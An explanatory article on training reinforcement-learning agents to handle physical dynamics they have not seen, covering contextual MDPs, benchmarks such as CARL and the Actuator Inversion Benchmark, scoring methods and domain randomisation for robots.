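# Training reinforcement-learning agents for dynamics they have not seen: context-based methods and domain randomisation

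## What it means to act under dynamics never trained on

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Agents for robots usually practise in simulation, because practice on hardware takes too long and can damage the robot. Every simulation sets values for physical quantities such as the robot's mass, the floor's friction and the force a motor produces for a given command. An agent trained under one set of values often fails under another. The two main remedies are domain randomisation and context-based methods. Domain randomisation trains the agent under many sets of values, so that its behaviour has to work across all of them. Context-based methods give the agent the current values, or have it estimate them as it acts.

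A walking robot that takes on a load is a typical case. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) put 5 kg of battery packs on the back of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that weighs 15.7 kg, and had it walk forward. The same neural network controlled the legs in every trial. In ten trials, this controller received a fixed description of the unloaded robot, and the robot failed every time, after about four seconds on average. In another ten, a second network estimated the trunk mass and joint properties from the last 0.4 seconds of movement and passed the estimate to the controller. The robot succeeded in five of these trials, and the average time to failure rose to about ten seconds. Ten trials is a small sample, but with half the load the robot also succeeded more often with the estimate (seven times) than with the fixed description (three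 times).

The controller's training in simulation had covered trunks up to 7 kg heavier than normal and motors at 50 to 150 per cent of their usual strength, so it could probably already produce a gait for a 5 kg load. In the first ten trials, however, it lacked a correct description of the robot it was controlling.

An agent trained under only one set of values has not learned to adjust its behaviour when they change. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) trained a standard agent on Pendulum, a toy task of swinging a rod upright that the field has long regarded as solved. They then multiplied one quantity at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the starting angle or speed hardly affected returns, but changing gravity or the length of the rod led to poor returns at several settings. Some of the loss comes from the task itself, because some settings make it harder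 for any agent and a few may make it impossible.

### The decision problem and its context

The usual mathematical model of such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$, which for the Go2 includes the position and speed of every joint. It then uses a rule called the policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, to choose an action $a_t$, here a target position for each of twelve joints. The environment returns a reward and a new state. The transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state, and they depend on mass, friction and motor strength. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish). A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less.

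Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended this description from one problem to a family of them. A contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) is a tuple $(\mathcal{C}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{M})$. Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of contexts, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, and $\mathcal{M}$ a function that assigns an MDP to every context $c$:

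$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P^c, r^c, \rho^c)$$

The states and actions are the same throughout the family. The dynamics $P^c$, the reward $r^c$ and the distribution of starting states $\rho^c$ may all depend on the context, which stays constant within an episode. Hallak and his co-authors had in mind a website that must choose pages for a visitor whose age and gender are unknown. They kept the context separate from the state because states with different contexts never lead to one another when the context is fixed, so a single large MDP would only be several disconnected ones.

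For a robot, the context is the list of physical parameters that determine its dynamics, such as mass, gravity, or the sign of an actuator, which determines whether a command pushes forwards or backwards. Studies of changed dynamics usually hold the reward constant. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explicitly sets $r^c = r$ for every context. The loaded Go2 is likewise still rewarded for walking at the commanded speed.

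Training then means finding the policy with the highest average return over the training contexts $c_1, \dots, c_N$:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{G(\pi, c_1) + \dots + G(\pi, c_N)}{N}, \qquad G(\pi, c) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $G(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of the policy in context $c$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The expectation is over randomness in both the policy and the dynamics. Averaging over contexts can hide failures, since a policy that gets a full score in eighteen of twenty contexts and zero in the other two still averages 90 per cent. Benjamins and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an optimal policy must act optimally in every context, but they note that such a policy may not exist.

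### What "zero-shot" permits

Zero-shot generalisation is performance in contexts absent from training. The agent may use memory of the current episode, but its network's weights stay fixed at test time. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states the problem formally. A problem consists of a CMDP, a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The learning algorithm gets a fixed budget of interaction with the training contexts and must produce a policy. The policy's score is its expected return in the test contexts. The algorithm may not train in the test contexts or collect data from them beforehand.

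The policy in this definition takes the whole history of the episode as input, so it can change its behaviour as evidence comes in. The score covers the entire episode, so poor performance while the agent is finding out what has changed counts against it. The Go2's estimator fits this definition, since its weights stay frozen and its memory covers only the last twenty time steps. A test context may lie between values the agent has trained on (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation), and both count as zero-shot.

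Fine-tuning breaks the rule because it keeps adjusting the weights on data from the new environment. Meta-learning, which trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly, often breaks it too. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid et al., 2024) describes typical meta-learning methods as few-shot, meaning that the agent adapts to a limited amount of new experience in the test setting.

The same system can act zero-shot or draw on practice. The walking controller in *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) was trained on randomly generated robot bodies and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. Its score measures progress towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1. On ten robots that it had never trained on, it averaged 0.96 on the first attempt, which is a zero-shot result, and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. The gain was largest on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, where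 the score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. The weights did not change in either condition. The result after practice is not zero-shot only because the agent could remember earlier attempts, including its falls.

The phrase "zero-shot reinforcement learning" can cause confusion because it also has a wider meaning. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, applies it to any agent that must handle a new task or domain without practice, and treats generalisation to new tasks separately from generalisation to new dynamics. A new task here means a new reward function, so the agent learns from data gathered in pursuit of one goal and must then pursue another. The two problems differ in what the agent can find out for itself. A robot can discover that its trunk is heavier by moving, but Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent often needs some indication of its goal when the reward varies.

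There are good reasons to forbid a policy from learning after deployment. Kirk and colleagues argue that current algorithms often need too much data, and take too many risks while learning, to be trained on real equipment. They add that in high-stakes uses someone may have to verify or audit the policy, and would have to do so again after every update to the weights. They also concede that many real deployments could relax the rule. Even then, a policy that keeps learning has to perform tolerably when it is first deployed.

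### Why a hidden context makes the problem partially observed

In an ordinary MDP, the current state contains everything relevant to the future. This is no longer true when the context is hidden, because the same state can have different consequences in different contexts. Kirk and colleagues therefore treat a CMDP as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the agent receives only part of the true state. The true state is the pair $(s, c)$, and an agent without the context receives only $s$.

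An example adapted from Benjamins and colleagues shows how an agent can lose reward when it does not know the context. From a starting state, action A leads to a reward of 10 and action B to a reward of 1. In a second context, the two actions swap their effects. Both contexts are equally likely, and nothing in the starting state distinguishes them. A memoryless policy, which receives only the current state, chooses A with some probability $p$. It earns $10p + (1-p)$ on average in the first context and $p + 10(1-p)$ in the second. The mean of the two is 5.5 for any value of $p$, so training cannot improve it. An agent that receives the context can choose the better action in each case and earn 10.

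An agent with memory can recover most of the difference if it faces the same choice repeatedly. Over ten choices in one episode, it can try A once, note the result, and choose correctly the other nine times, for an average of $(5.5 + 9 \times 10)/10 = 9.55$ per choice. Benjamins and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can be sure of acting optimally in every context only if it takes the context as an input. A history of recent steps can stand in for that input, but the agent must first take the steps needed to collect it.

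Sometimes, though, an agent has little to infer about a hidden context. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) describe an agent on a grid where a hidden wind pushes it towards one wall after each move. On the open floor the agent drifts downwind, so its position already gives evidence about the wind. Along the downwind wall the push has no effect, so knowing the wind would help little.

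One experiment measured how much knowing the true context, in this case the wind, would improve the best possible prediction of an agent's next state beyond what the current state and action allow. The measure was 0.871 when all winds were weighted equally at every interior position. It fell to 0.077 at the positions a randomly moving agent actually reached, with each wind weighted by how often it brought the agent there. Moving the agent to a random position every ten steps, which erases the accumulated drift, raised it to 0.411. The resets also changed which positions the agent visited, so they do not isolate the effect of losing the evidence that drift gives about the wind. The experiment tested only prediction and included no trained policies. The results are still reason for caution when a memoryless agent copes well with hidden parameters, because the state itself may reveal them.

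Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, found that an agent can face partial observability even when the context is part of the state it observes. The uncertainty comes from training on too few contexts. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a map that identifies the enclosure exactly, or it can peek through the windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos the map works better, because the robot can learn to read those maps perfectly. On new maps it makes mistakes, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of them correctly, peeking works better.

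They call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP, "epistemic" because the uncertainty lies in the agent's knowledge. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training experience and $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ the probability, given that experience, that the true environment is $M$. Each episode draws one $M$ from this distribution and keeps it fixed, and the agent is never shown which one it got. Provided that the prior beliefs behind the distribution are sound, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this constructed problem:

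$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

The best policy generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which $M$ applies. Ghosh and colleagues illustrated this with a game in which an agent guesses a picture's label until it is right and loses a point for each wrong guess. A standard agent that misread a new picture kept repeating the same wrong answer. A variant that ruled out each failed guess performed the same in training and better on new pictures.

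Those experiments used images and video games, so their relevance to physical parameters rests on the theory, which does apply to dynamics. For example, a robot that has trained with twenty different loads and can measure its payload exactly still has to guess how a new load will affect its balance. It can correct that guess during its first few steps if its policy can remember and use what happened in them.

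### Three kinds of agent

Benad and colleagues classify agents by whether and how they obtain the context. A context-unaware agent receives no context, a context-aware agent receives the true value, and a context-inferred agent uses an estimate made from its own recent experience. Domain randomisation produces context-unaware agents, since it trains one policy across many sampled contexts without giving it the context as input.

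| Kind of agent | What the policy receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context-unaware, memoryless | Current state $s_t$ | Domain randomisation in its plain form |
| Context-unaware, history-based | Current state and earlier states and actions | LocoFormer |
| Context-aware | $s_t$ and the true context $c$ | A walking controller given its exact trunk mass |
| Context-inferred | $s_t$ and an estimate of the context | The Go2 with its estimator |

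The boundary between the second row and the fourth is partly a matter of convention. Benad and colleagues class Amago, an agent with a recurrent memory, as context-unaware, although such a memory can accumulate information about the context. LocoFormer fits the same description. When Liu and colleagues ran it on four humanoid variants, its internal activity was similar for all of them at first but had separated into distinct clusters by five seconds. The label depends on whether the designer built in a separate step to estimate the context, and it indicates little about what the network ends up representing. Biedenkapp, in *Contextual Intelligence*, instead counts agents that infer the context as context-aware.

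The Go2's failed trials fit the third row, except that the description of the robot's body that the controller was built to receive was wrong. A context-aware policy can therefore fail because its context is inaccurate, a risk that a context-unaware policy does not have.

Hypernetworks and world models recur in agents of the second and third kinds. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, so the context can alter the policy's computation directly instead of being one more input. A world model is a learned simulator in which an agent can train on imagined trajectories. Prasanna and colleagues compared versions of Dreamer, an agent built around a world model, with and without access to the context. They liken the version without access to domain randomisation, but add that learning to predict observations may lead the model to infer the context anyway.

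## Choosing the training and test conditions, and how to score

A test of zero-shot generalisation involves five decisions, and the tester should make all of them before training starts:

1. List the physical parameters that could change in use.
2. Give each parameter a training range.
3. Hold out test contexts, some inside those ranges and some outside them.
4. Fix the number of contexts, training runs and test episodes.
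5. Choose the score.

### Parameters, ranges and held-out contexts

The simulator limits what a tester can vary. Kirk and colleagues distinguish controllable environments, where the researcher sets a quantity such as friction directly, from procedurally generated ones, where a random seed determines everything. With a seed, the tester can choose how many contexts the agent trains on but cannot place a test context at a known distance from the training contexts. A test of changed dynamics therefore needs a controllable environment. Of the 55 environments in their 2021 survey, 19 varied the dynamics, and only one of those varied nothing else.

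The type of parameter also matters. Mass is ordered, so 1.0 kg lies between 0.5 kg and 1.5 kg, but a motor's direction is a category with nothing between normal and reversed. Prasanna and colleagues studied only continuous parameters because they consider generalisation to unseen discrete values ill-defined.

Jeen used a very small version of the split. He trained agents with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at 1.0 times (interpolation) and 2.0 times (extrapolation).

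With two parameters there are more cases. Suppose that training covers friction from 0.5 to 1.0 and gravity from 0.5 to 1.0, in every combination. The protocol of Kirk and colleagues then separates three kinds of test context:

| Test context | Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in range | 0.7 | 0.8 | Interpolation |
| One in range | 0.7 | 1.3 | Mixed (extrapolation on one parameter) |
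| Neither in range | 0.2 | 1.3 | Extrapolation on both |

A fourth kind arises if the two parameters never vary together in training. The agent might train with friction from 0.5 to 1.0 while gravity stays at 1.0, and with gravity from 0.5 to 1.0 while friction stays at 1.0. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 then combines two values the agent has seen only separately, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. It is harder than ordinary interpolation because the agent has had no chance to learn how the two changes interact.

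These labels are not standard. Benjamins and colleagues call a test interpolation if at least part of the test context lies within the training distribution, so they would count the mixed case in the table as interpolation, while Kirk and colleagues would count it as extrapolation. Anyone comparing "extrapolation" scores from two papers has to look up the ranges each paper used.

Kirk and colleagues also rank the tests by difficulty. Interpolation on an ordered parameter is probably the easiest, followed by new combinations that involve a category, extrapolation on an ordered parameter, and categories that never occurred in training. They see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly without prior knowledge, strong assumptions about the variation, or adaptation during the episode. Wider training ranges and more training contexts make any of these tests easier, so a result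 means little unless the paper states both.

### CARL: familiar tasks with adjustable physics

Benjamins and colleagues built the CARL (Context-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning) library by adding adjustable contexts to existing environments. It has 20 environments with continuous or discrete actions. Most are physical simulations, including small control tasks such as CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), walking robots from the Brax simulator, and tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies. The library also includes Super Mario levels and a task of designing RNA sequences that fold into a given structure.

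The environments expose 145 context parameters. About 99 per cent of them affect the dynamics and 4 per cent affect the reward. In Fetch, where a simulated body has to reach a target area, the user can set gravity, friction, joint stiffness, angular damping, actuator strength and torso mass, as well as the target's size and distance. The user also defines the distribution for each parameter, and so can measure how far outside the training range an agent's performance starts to fall.

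Of CARL's parameters, 91 per cent are continuous and the rest are categorical or discrete. Its designers also require that a change leave the task's purpose intact. They rule out negative gravity, for example, because the body would fly upwards and never reach its goal. CARL is therefore well suited to gradual shifts. Benad and colleagues point out that it does not target abrupt changes in what an action does, such as a reversed motor.

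Meta-World, another widely used benchmark, varies the task. It contains 50 robotic manipulation tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button, and moves the goals and objects around within each one. The dynamics within a task stay fixed, as Benad and colleagues note, so an agent could master all 50 without encountering a heavier arm or a motor that runs backwards.

### The Actuator Inversion Benchmark

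Benad and colleagues designed the Actuator Inversion Benchmark (AIB) for abrupt changes. It has 15 environments, counting easy and hard versions separately. Ten of these have non-overlapping contexts, meaning that no single memoryless policy can perform well in every context. For two of the ten, this classification rests on experimental results. The non-overlap comes from three sources.

Sign inversion occurs in five environments. A context value $c$ of $+1$ or $-1$ multiplies the action before it takes effect:

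$$P^c(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, c \cdot a)$$

With $c = -1$, a command to push left pushes right. The five environments are DI (double integrator), in which the agent pushes a point mass across a plane to a goal; Cartpole; Cheetah, a running robot; and two versions of Reacher, in which a two-link arm must touch a target.

Three more environments swap control channels. In DI-Perm, the command $(a_x, a_y)$ acts as $(a_y, a_x)$, so a sideways command moves the mass forwards. In the two Reacher-Perm environments, the shoulder command controls the wrist and the wrist command controls the shoulder.

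The last two, ODE and ODE-$k$, have polynomial dynamics and no switch at all. In ODE, the agent has to hold a number $x$ near zero, and its action $a$ determines how fast $x$ changes:

$$\dot{x} = c_1 a + c_2 a^2$$

Suppose $x$ is positive, so the agent needs $\dot{x}$ to be negative. With $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 4$, the action $a = -0.25$ gives $-0.5 + 0.25 = -0.25$, which moves $x$ towards zero. If $c_1$ is $-2$, the same action gives $+0.75$ and moves $x$ away from zero. The required sign of the action therefore flips as $c_1$ passes through zero, even though $c_1$ varies smoothly. The size of the action also matters. With the original coefficients, a stronger action of $a = -1$ gives $-2 + 4 = +2$, which moves $x$ away from zero. ODE-$k$ extends the polynomial to $k$ coefficients.

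The other five environments vary two ordinary physical quantities and serve as a comparison. They are DI-Friction, BallInCup (swinging a ball into a cup), two walking robots and a hopping robot. The table gives the ranges for some of the environments.

| Environment | Parameter | Training range | Test range outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI-Perm | Mass | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.5, or 1.5 to 2.0 |
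| | Channels | Normal, swapped | Normal, swapped |
| Cartpole | Pole length | 0.3 to 0.85 | 0.1 to 0.3, or 0.85 to 2.0 |
| | Actuator | Normal, reversed | Normal, reversed |
| ODE | $c_1$ and $c_2$, each | −5 to 5 | −10 to −5, or 5 to 10 |
| DI-Friction | Mass and friction, each | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.5, or 1.5 to 2.0 |
| BallInCup | Gravity | 8 to 12 | 1 to 8, or 12 to 20 |
| | Tendon length | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.1 to 0.24, or 0.36 to 0.5 |

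A separate interpolation set draws new values from inside the training ranges. No exact context appears in more than one set.

Both actuator modes occur in the training set and in both test sets, and only the values of the continuous parameter are new at test. In Cartpole, the agent trains with normal and reversed motors, then is tested with both on a longer or shorter pole. A high score is evidence that the agent can tell familiar modes apart under unfamiliar physics, but not that it could cope with a reversed motor if it had trained only with normal ones.

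The out-of-range scores also cover two of the cases in Kirk and colleagues' protocol, so an average over all the environments mixes the two. Cartpole is the mixed case, because the pole length is out of range but the mode is familiar. In ODE and DI-Friction, both parameters are out of range.

### Contexts, training runs and episodes

Benad and colleagues draw 20 contexts for each of the three sets. They train each method ten times from different random seeds and test every trained agent for ten episodes per context. This gives $20 \times 10 \times 10 = 2{,}000$ test episodes per set for each method in each environment, but only ten independent training runs. More episodes would measure each trained agent more precisely, but judging how much the result depends on a lucky seed requires more training runs.

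The number of training contexts varies a lot between studies. Benjamins and colleagues used 64 in one CARL experiment and 1,000 in another. AIB uses 20, a sparser sample that makes it easier for the agent to learn the particular contexts instead of the pattern behind them. The training budget also matters. AIB allows 100,000 to 500,000 steps per context, or 2 to 10 million in total.

The most useful evidence on how many runs to use comes from video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples of those runs to see how much the conclusions varied. The median score, the usual summary, needed about 50 to 100 runs before its uncertainty became acceptably small, but most published studies on this benchmark had used three or five.

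They recommend reporting an interval with every score, calculated by the stratified bootstrap. This method randomly resamples the existing runs within each task, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated scores forms the interval. In their tests this worked well with as few as ten runs per game, but intervals from three runs were too narrow. Ten seeds is therefore a defensible choice for AIB, although scores on physical control tasks may vary differently from scores on Atari games.

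The tester must also decide in advance which version of the agent to score. Some studies report the best score reached at any point in training, and others report the final one. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice could affect scores more than the choice of algorithm. The algorithm DER had appeared worse than CURL, but CURL's developers had used a version of the best-score method. Scored the same way, DER did far better than CURL's published result. In a zero-shot test, picking the best version by its score in the test contexts would also mean using data from those contexts, which the test forbids.

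### Turning returns into a score

Raw returns are not comparable across environments. In AIB the return in DI can range from 0 to 100, and the return in WalkerGym, one of the walking robots, from 0 to 5,000. A plain average would mostly reflect WalkerGym. Benad and colleagues therefore rescale each return $J$ using a lower and an upper bound for the environment:

$$x = \frac{J - J_{\text{lo}}}{J_{\text{hi}} - J_{\text{lo}}}$$

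A return of 50 in DI and one of 2,500 in WalkerGym both become 0.5.

The bounds are the same for every context in an environment, so the score makes no allowance for contexts that are harder for any agent. A score of 0.6 under very strong gravity might be the best possible. To correct for this, Benjamins and colleagues propose the optimality gap, which is the difference between the best achievable return in each context and the return of the tested policy, averaged over contexts. The best return is usually unknown, so they estimate it by training a specialist agent in each context. This is expensive, and a specialist may itself fall short of the best. (Agarwal and colleagues use the same term for something else, the average shortfall below a fixed target score such as 1.0.)

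Another common measure is the generalisation gap, which is the training return minus the test return. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement, because a policy that acts at random in both settings has a gap of about zero.

To combine scores from many runs and environments, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0.05, 0.60, 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.99. The one failed run lowers their mean to 0.67, while the IQM averages only the four middle scores and comes to 0.73. The IQM also varies less from one set of runs to another than the median does, because it averages half of the scores, whereas the median depends on only the one or two in the middle.

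Probability of improvement measures how reliably one method beats another. Let $p_m$ be the chance that a single run of method $X$ outscores a single run of method $Y$ on task $m$. The measure averages this chance over all $M$ tasks:

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_M}{M}$$

Suppose that on one task $X$ scores 0.80, 0.82 and 0.50, and $Y$ scores 0.78, 0.79 and 0.81. $X$ wins five of the nine possible pairings of their runs, so the estimated probability that $X$ beats $Y$ is 56 per cent. The measure ignores the size of each win or loss, so it favours $X$ even though $X$ has the lower mean, 0.71 against 0.79. On Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, Agarwal and colleagues found that several published improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70 per cent of beating the method they were compared with.

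### What averages and percentages conceal

The following invented scores compare two policies on a robot in four contexts, each with a different load.

| Policy | 1 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg | 4 kg | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Policy A has the higher mean, although it fails completely with the heaviest load. Taking the IQM over contexts is even more misleading, because it discards the zero and leaves A far ahead. Trimming makes sense when a low score comes from an unlucky training run, but a low score caused by a particular physical condition may be what the test was meant to find.

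Benad and colleagues average over the 20 contexts before they calculate the IQM, so a failure in one context lowers the score, but the score doesn't show which context caused it. They also publish the results for each context separately. Researchers with less space could report the score in the worst context, or the share of contexts above a minimum acceptable score.

Benjamins and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on CartPole. They trained one agent across 64 pole lengths, without telling it the length, and compared it with specialists trained on one length each. The general agent's average return was at least 30 points lower, which they did not consider a huge drop, but the agent also completed about 40 per cent fewer episodes.

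Average percentage gains can mislead because a low starting score inflates the percentage. Suppose a new method raises the score from 0.05 to 0.15 in one environment and from 0.60 to 0.75 in another. The gains are 200 per cent and 25 per cent, for an average of 112.5 per cent. The first environment has the larger percentage gain, even though its score rose by less and the agent still fails there most of the time. Averaging the scores first gives a rise from 0.325 to 0.45, or 38 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues found the same distortion on Procgen, where researchers often divide each score by that of a standard algorithm, PPO. They found that a few games with very large ratios dominated the mean, and they recommend rescaling each score between the game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

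## Training one policy on randomised dynamics

Domain randomisation is the simplest way to prepare an agent for a test of this kind. It needs only a simulator with adjustable physics and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The procedure has six steps:

1. Calibrate the simulator roughly against the real system, and list the parameters that may differ or change.
2. Choose a range for each parameter and a distribution $\rho(c)$ over the contexts inside those ranges.
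3. At the start of each episode, draw a context $c$ from $\rho$ and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
4. Run the current policy without giving it $c$, and add the experience to a common pool.
5. Update the policy on batches from the pool, which mix many contexts, and return to step 3.
6. When training is complete, freeze the weights and deploy the policy.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used this procedure to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from 0.25 to 4 times its default), joint damping (from 0.2 to 20 times) and the puck's friction coefficient (from 0.1 to 5). They drew these values on a logarithmic scale, so halving a mass was as likely as doubling it. Uniform sampling from 0.25 to 4 would have made each segment heavier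 than its default in 80 per cent of episodes. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, which ran in eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

Within each episode, the time between actions also changed at every step, to imitate delays in the arm's controller, and so did the noise added to the sensor readings.

### What the objective rewards

Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average return over the sampling distribution:

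$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \rho}\left[G(\pi, c)\right]$$

As before, $G(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. The objective does not protect the worst context, and it does not ask for the best policy in each one. Suppose that a walking robot has two gaits and cannot tell a dry floor from an icy one:

| Gait | Return on dry floor | Return on ice | Average with 10% ice | Average with 50% ice |
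|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 | 92 | 60 |
| Careful | 85 | 70 | 83.5 | 77.5 |

If one training episode in ten takes place on ice, domain randomisation favours the fast gait, which does badly on ice. A designer who cared most about the worst case would choose the careful gait. A robot that could detect which floor it was on could switch between the two gaits and average 97.

The preferred gait changes once ice makes up more than about 23 per cent of episodes, even though the range of floors is the same. The designer therefore has to choose which conditions to include in training and how often each one occurs.

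Control engineers used average-case objectives of this kind before the term "domain randomisation" existed, as Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*. Control engineering also has separate methods for the worst case, and one counterpart in reinforcement learning is adversarial training. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of ways to transfer policies from simulation to hardware, describes a version in which a second agent learns to apply disturbances that destabilise the first.

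### From random images to random physics

The term "domain randomisation" comes from a study of vision, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Tobin, Fong and colleagues used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to train a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. The training images were crude renderings with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and up to ten irrelevant objects on the table. On real photographs the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, and a robot using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. When the researchers left the irrelevant objects out of training, the error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

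Peng and colleagues applied the idea to dynamics, comparing four policies trained only in simulation. The most elaborate used an LSTM, a network that updates an internal memory at every step. The table gives the share of episodes in which the puck finished on its target.

| Policy | Simulation, random dynamics | Real arm | Trials on real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM memory | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
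| Memoryless | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomisation | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

The policy trained without randomisation never succeeded on the real arm. The LSTM policy still succeeded in 91 per cent of trials after the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, which changed how it slid.

They also retrained the LSTM policy several times, each time leaving out one source of variation. The success rate on the real arm fell from 0.89 to 0.64 with fixed segment masses, 0.48 with fixed puck friction, 0.29 with a fixed time between actions, and 0.25 without sensor noise. The two largest drops came from timing and sensor noise, which a designer who randomised only the obvious physical quantities would have missed.

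The technique has since become one of the most common ways to prepare simulated policies for hardware. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained and tested without randomisation stayed upright in simulation about as often as the randomised ones. But on the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomisation vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

### Widening the ranges automatically

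Choosing dozens of ranges by hand is slow, and the choices can go out of date. A team at OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to a series of target orientations, using manually tuned ranges. The policy initially averaged 18.8 targets in a row. When the team reran it after changes to the hand and the simulator, it averaged 4.0.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced the hand-tuned ranges with automatic domain randomisation. At first, every range contains a single value, which the team measured on the real hand. The algorithm then repeats these steps alongside ordinary training:

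1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the lower or upper limit of its current range.
2. Draw all the other parameters from their current ranges, run the policy, and record its score.
3. After enough scores for that limit, compare their average with two thresholds.
4. If the average is above the higher threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is below the lower threshold, move the limit inwards.

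Training can widen the range of friction gradually, adding slightly more slippery or sticky surfaces only once the policy can cope with the current ones. For example, if friction ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and the policy does well at 1.1, the upper limit might move to 1.15.

The team tested the method on the block task, where a perfect score is 50 targets in a row. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

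| Ranges | Mean score in simulation | Mean score on real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulation test used the hand-set ranges, which favoured the policy trained on them. Akkaya and colleagues measured breadth by the average logarithm of the range widths. By that measure, a typical automatic range was at least 1.6 times as wide as a hand-set one after equal training, and at least 2.1 times as wide in the longest run. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic method because the team had not retuned the manual ranges for the modified hand, though avoiding that work was one reason for automating the choice of ranges.

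Widening the ranges gradually also made training faster. The team copied the automatic ranges at four stages, held each set fixed, and trained new policies on it from scratch. Training took longer with wider fixed ranges, and the run with growing ranges reached high scores sooner than any of the fixed-range runs. With the same method and about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the hand learned to solve a Rubik's cube. Conventional software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy controlled the hand.

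Later methods automate the choice differently. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) learns to sample the more informative contexts within fixed outer ranges. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) makes the distribution as broad as it can while the policy still succeeds often enough.

Other methods fit the distribution to data from the real system. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) refines it repeatedly by running the policy on the robot. Offline domain randomisation, which *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses, fits it once to existing recordings and then trains the policy. Both concentrate training on plausible dynamics. However, if the recordings come from the test context, the result is not zero-shot under the strict definition of Kirk and colleagues, even though the policy's weights stay fixed at test time.

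### When wider ranges stop helping

On the robot hand, broader ranges went with better transfer, but other studies have found that ranges can be too broad. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), researchers trained a humanoid robot's walking policy with narrow, intermediate and wide ranges, and measured how far its forward speed strayed from the commanded speed. The error was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate and 0.27 m/s with wide. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. Three settings are too few to locate the best width.

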